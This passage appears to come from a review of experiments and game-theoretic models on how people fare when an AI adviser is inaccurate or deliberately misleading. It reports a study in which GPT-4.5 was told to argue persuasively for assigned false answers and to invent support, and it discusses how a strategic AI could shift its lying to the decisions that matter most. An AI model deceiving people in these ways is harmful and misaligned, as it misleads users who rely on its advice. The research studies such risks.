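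One likely reason is that many people find lying unpleasant. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025), in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, cite a 2005 experiment by Gneezy among the evidence that some people dislike lying more than others.

Receivers depart from the theory too. In some experiments they trust messages too much, even though they know the sender's incentives. In others they discount messages too heavily, because of risk aversion or general distrust.

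In the coin game, where the equilibrium rates of lying and believing are both one half, less lying by the sender and more trust by the receiver help the receiver only in combination. If only one of them departs from equilibrium in this way, the receiver is still right half the time. A receiver who believes 80 per cent of messages is right 62 per cent of the time when the sender lies 30 per cent of the time, but only 26 per cent of the time when the sender lies 90 per cent of the time. A habit of trust that helps among fairly honest people can therefore leave someone well below $V_0$ when an AI lies more than people do.

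When interests partly overlap, the human's mistakes do less harm. In the Crawford-Sobel game with a bias of 0.1, the human's loss in the best equilibrium is 0.031. An honest sender reduces this to zero if the human fully believes the message. An overcautious human who moves only halfway from 1/2 to the number in the message loses some of this benefit, but the resulting loss of 0.021 is still lower than in equilibrium and a quarter of the no-advice loss of 0.083.

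High stakes can remove the extra honesty. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy studied *Golden Balls*, a British television show in which two contestants talk and then each choose to split or steal a prize that averaged over £13,000. If one steals and the other splits, the one who steals takes everything. Almost all contestants said they would split, but 46 per cent stole. A viewer who believed every promise would be right about 54 per cent of the time, about as often as one who always predicted "split" without listening. The promises are therefore close to babbling, but the conversations contain clues, and a simple algorithm trained on them predicted the choices significantly better than viewers did.

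### People advised by an AI that is often wrong

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) compared people's accuracy with and without advice from an AI of varying quality. The researchers showed 545 people in the United States five transcripts each from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s game show. In each transcript, three contestants claim to be the same person. Two are impostors who may lie, and the participant has to pick the real one. Random guessing is right a third of the time.

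Participants first made their own guesses, then saw an AI's guess for each transcript and could keep their answer or switch to the AI's. A correct final answer on a randomly chosen transcript earned them $3. The AI's guesses came from GPT-4, but Bhattacharya and colleagues selected the transcripts so that it was right 20, 40 or 60 per cent of the time. They told only half of the participants the accuracy rate.

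| AI's accuracy | Did participants know it? | Switched to the AI's guess | Final accuracy | Change from own guesses, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | no | 22% | 26% | −5 |
| 20% | yes | 14% | 25% | +0.4 |
| 40% | no | 24% | 38% | −2 |
| 40% | yes | 17% | 44% | +2 |
| 60% | no | 25% | 48% | +10 |
| 60% | yes | 23% | 46% | +10 |

Only the loss of 5 points and the two gains of 10 points are statistically significant. Participants who didn't know the AI's accuracy expected it to be about 60 per cent and switched at about the same rate whichever AI they had. The weak AI thus left people worse off than if they had relied on their own judgement, and telling them its accuracy removed the loss. This is what the theory of overestimated honesty predicts, with accuracy in place of honesty.

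Each participant answered before seeing the advice, so the experiment directly estimates how well the same person could do alone. It is less suited to comparing the AIs, because the transcripts differed for each AI accuracy rate. People's own guesses were right only 28 per cent of the time on the weak AI's set, compared with 41 and 37 per cent on the others.

The weak AI was inaccurate but had no goal of its own, and this limits what the experiment shows about deception. A simple model helps to estimate the difference. Suppose that people are right with probability $a$ on their own, the AI is right with probability $r$, and people adopt its answer with probability $s$ regardless of who is right. Advice then changes their accuracy by

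$$s\,(r-a)$$

Participants who didn't know the AI's quality had an initial accuracy of about 31 per cent with the weak AI and 38 per cent with the strong one. An $s$ of about 0.45 fits both the 5-point loss with the weak AI and the 10-point gain with the strong one. If participants placed the same trust in an AI that was always wrong, their accuracy would fall by about 14 points, from 31 to 17 per cent. An AI that sets out to mislead could therefore do more harm than the weak AI did.

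Disclosure might also work less well against a strategic AI. An error rate of 20 or 80 per cent stays the same after people learn of it, but an AI with a reason to mislead could change its rule once people started to discount its advice. The recovery in this experiment shows that people can use a known and fixed accuracy rate, which corresponds to an AI that has committed to a policy.

The experiment may also understate how useful an AI can be when people know it is usually wrong. If the AI is right only 20 per cent of the time, someone who rules out its choice and picks at random between the other two contestants will be right 40 per cent of the time, which is better than people did alone on those transcripts. Participants could only keep their own guess or switch to the AI's, so they could not rule out the AI's choice when it matched their own.

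### Experiments with a separate group that gets no advice

A group that sees no advice provides a cleaner baseline, since its members answer only once. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy included one in an experiment on the game show *Golden Balls*. Participants watched 20 clips and predicted who would steal. For some participants, an algorithm flagged four of the clips as showing a contestant very likely to steal or very likely to split.

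Flags that appeared before the clip made people's predictions significantly more accurate than the control group's. Flags that appeared afterwards had a weaker effect on predictions and no significant effect on accuracy. The algorithm's advice was honest, so this result shows that good advice can raise a person's payoff above $V_0$, but it doesn't show what bad advice does. Timing matters for bad advice too. Bhattacharya and colleagues showed people the AI's guess only after they had made their own, but people who read an AI's answer before thinking for themselves might follow it more often and lose more when it is wrong.

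*Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, by von Schenk and colleagues, also has a group without an AI. Its 2,040 participants each judged whether a written statement was true, and earned £0.50 for a correct answer. The algorithm, which was also designed to be accurate, was right 67 per cent of the time, though participants didn't know this. According to Bhattacharya and colleagues' summary, only a minority chose to consult the algorithm, but those who did almost always followed it. If most people don't consult an AI, its average effect on a population will be small even when its effect on its users is large.

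### People advised by an AI with instructions to mislead

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues tested deliberately false advice. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model to argue as persuasively as possible for an assigned answer and allowed it to make things up. The students knew that their adviser might not always be correct, but not that it was a language model or had an assigned answer. After each conversation, they answered the question again and then learned the correct answer.

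In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Each student had initially answered two of these four questions correctly and two incorrectly. The adviser that was always wrong disagreed with the student only when the student was right. When they disagreed, it changed the student's answer 56 per cent of the time in the first conversation and 35 per cent in the fourth.

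As a rough estimate from these rates, if students kept the wrong answers that the adviser supported, accuracy fell from 50 per cent to about 22 per cent in the first conversation. In the fourth, after three rounds of feedback, it still fell to about 33 per cent. A student who had worked out the adviser's rule could have been right every time by choosing the answer the adviser did not support, as with the constant liar in the coin game.

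In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the student on a question the student had been unsure about. The adviser was right for about half of the students. The table shows how often students adopted its answer.

| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Students who adopted its answer in the fifth |
|---|---|
| Always right | 95% |
| Right half the time | 80% |
| Always wrong | 61% |

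Overall, students accepted 82 per cent of the false answers and 76 per cent of the true ones. The difference was not significant, so they learned almost nothing about the truth from the quality of the arguments. Accuracy on this question went from 51 per cent before the conversation to 47 per cent after it, although most students who had been right became wrong and most who had been wrong became right. The net change depends on how often the adviser was right, which the researchers had set at about half.

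Students needed feedback to learn which models to trust. Across their four experiments, Jones and colleagues report that students with feedback followed a helpful model 67 per cent of the time and an unhelpful one 21 per cent. Without feedback, they followed the helpful model 38 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one 48 per cent. Outside the laboratory, people often can't check an AI's answers soon afterwards, if at all, so the results without feedback may be more typical.

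Students in the first experiment noticed that the unhelpful adviser was often wrong, but they thought it about as likely to be making honest mistakes as to be following instructions to mislead. This confusion could be harmful when advice is repeated, because a hostile adviser, unlike a mistaken one, can choose to lie on the decisions that matter most.

The baseline in this experiment is each student's first answer. No separate group answered the questions twice without an adviser, so some changes of mind may have had nothing to do with the AI. This is most likely in the fifth conversation, where Jones and colleagues estimate that an unsure student would switch by chance 40 per cent of the time. It is less likely for the first four questions, on which average confidence was 91 per cent.

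*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) compares people who discussed a decision with ChatGPT, with another person or with nobody. Its 572 participants either decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity or advised others on that choice. Neither kind of advice changed how much the deciders gave. The researchers promised everyone that the study involved no deception, and the right donation depends on the giver's own values, so the result can't show whether a misleading AI would leave people better or worse off than no AI.
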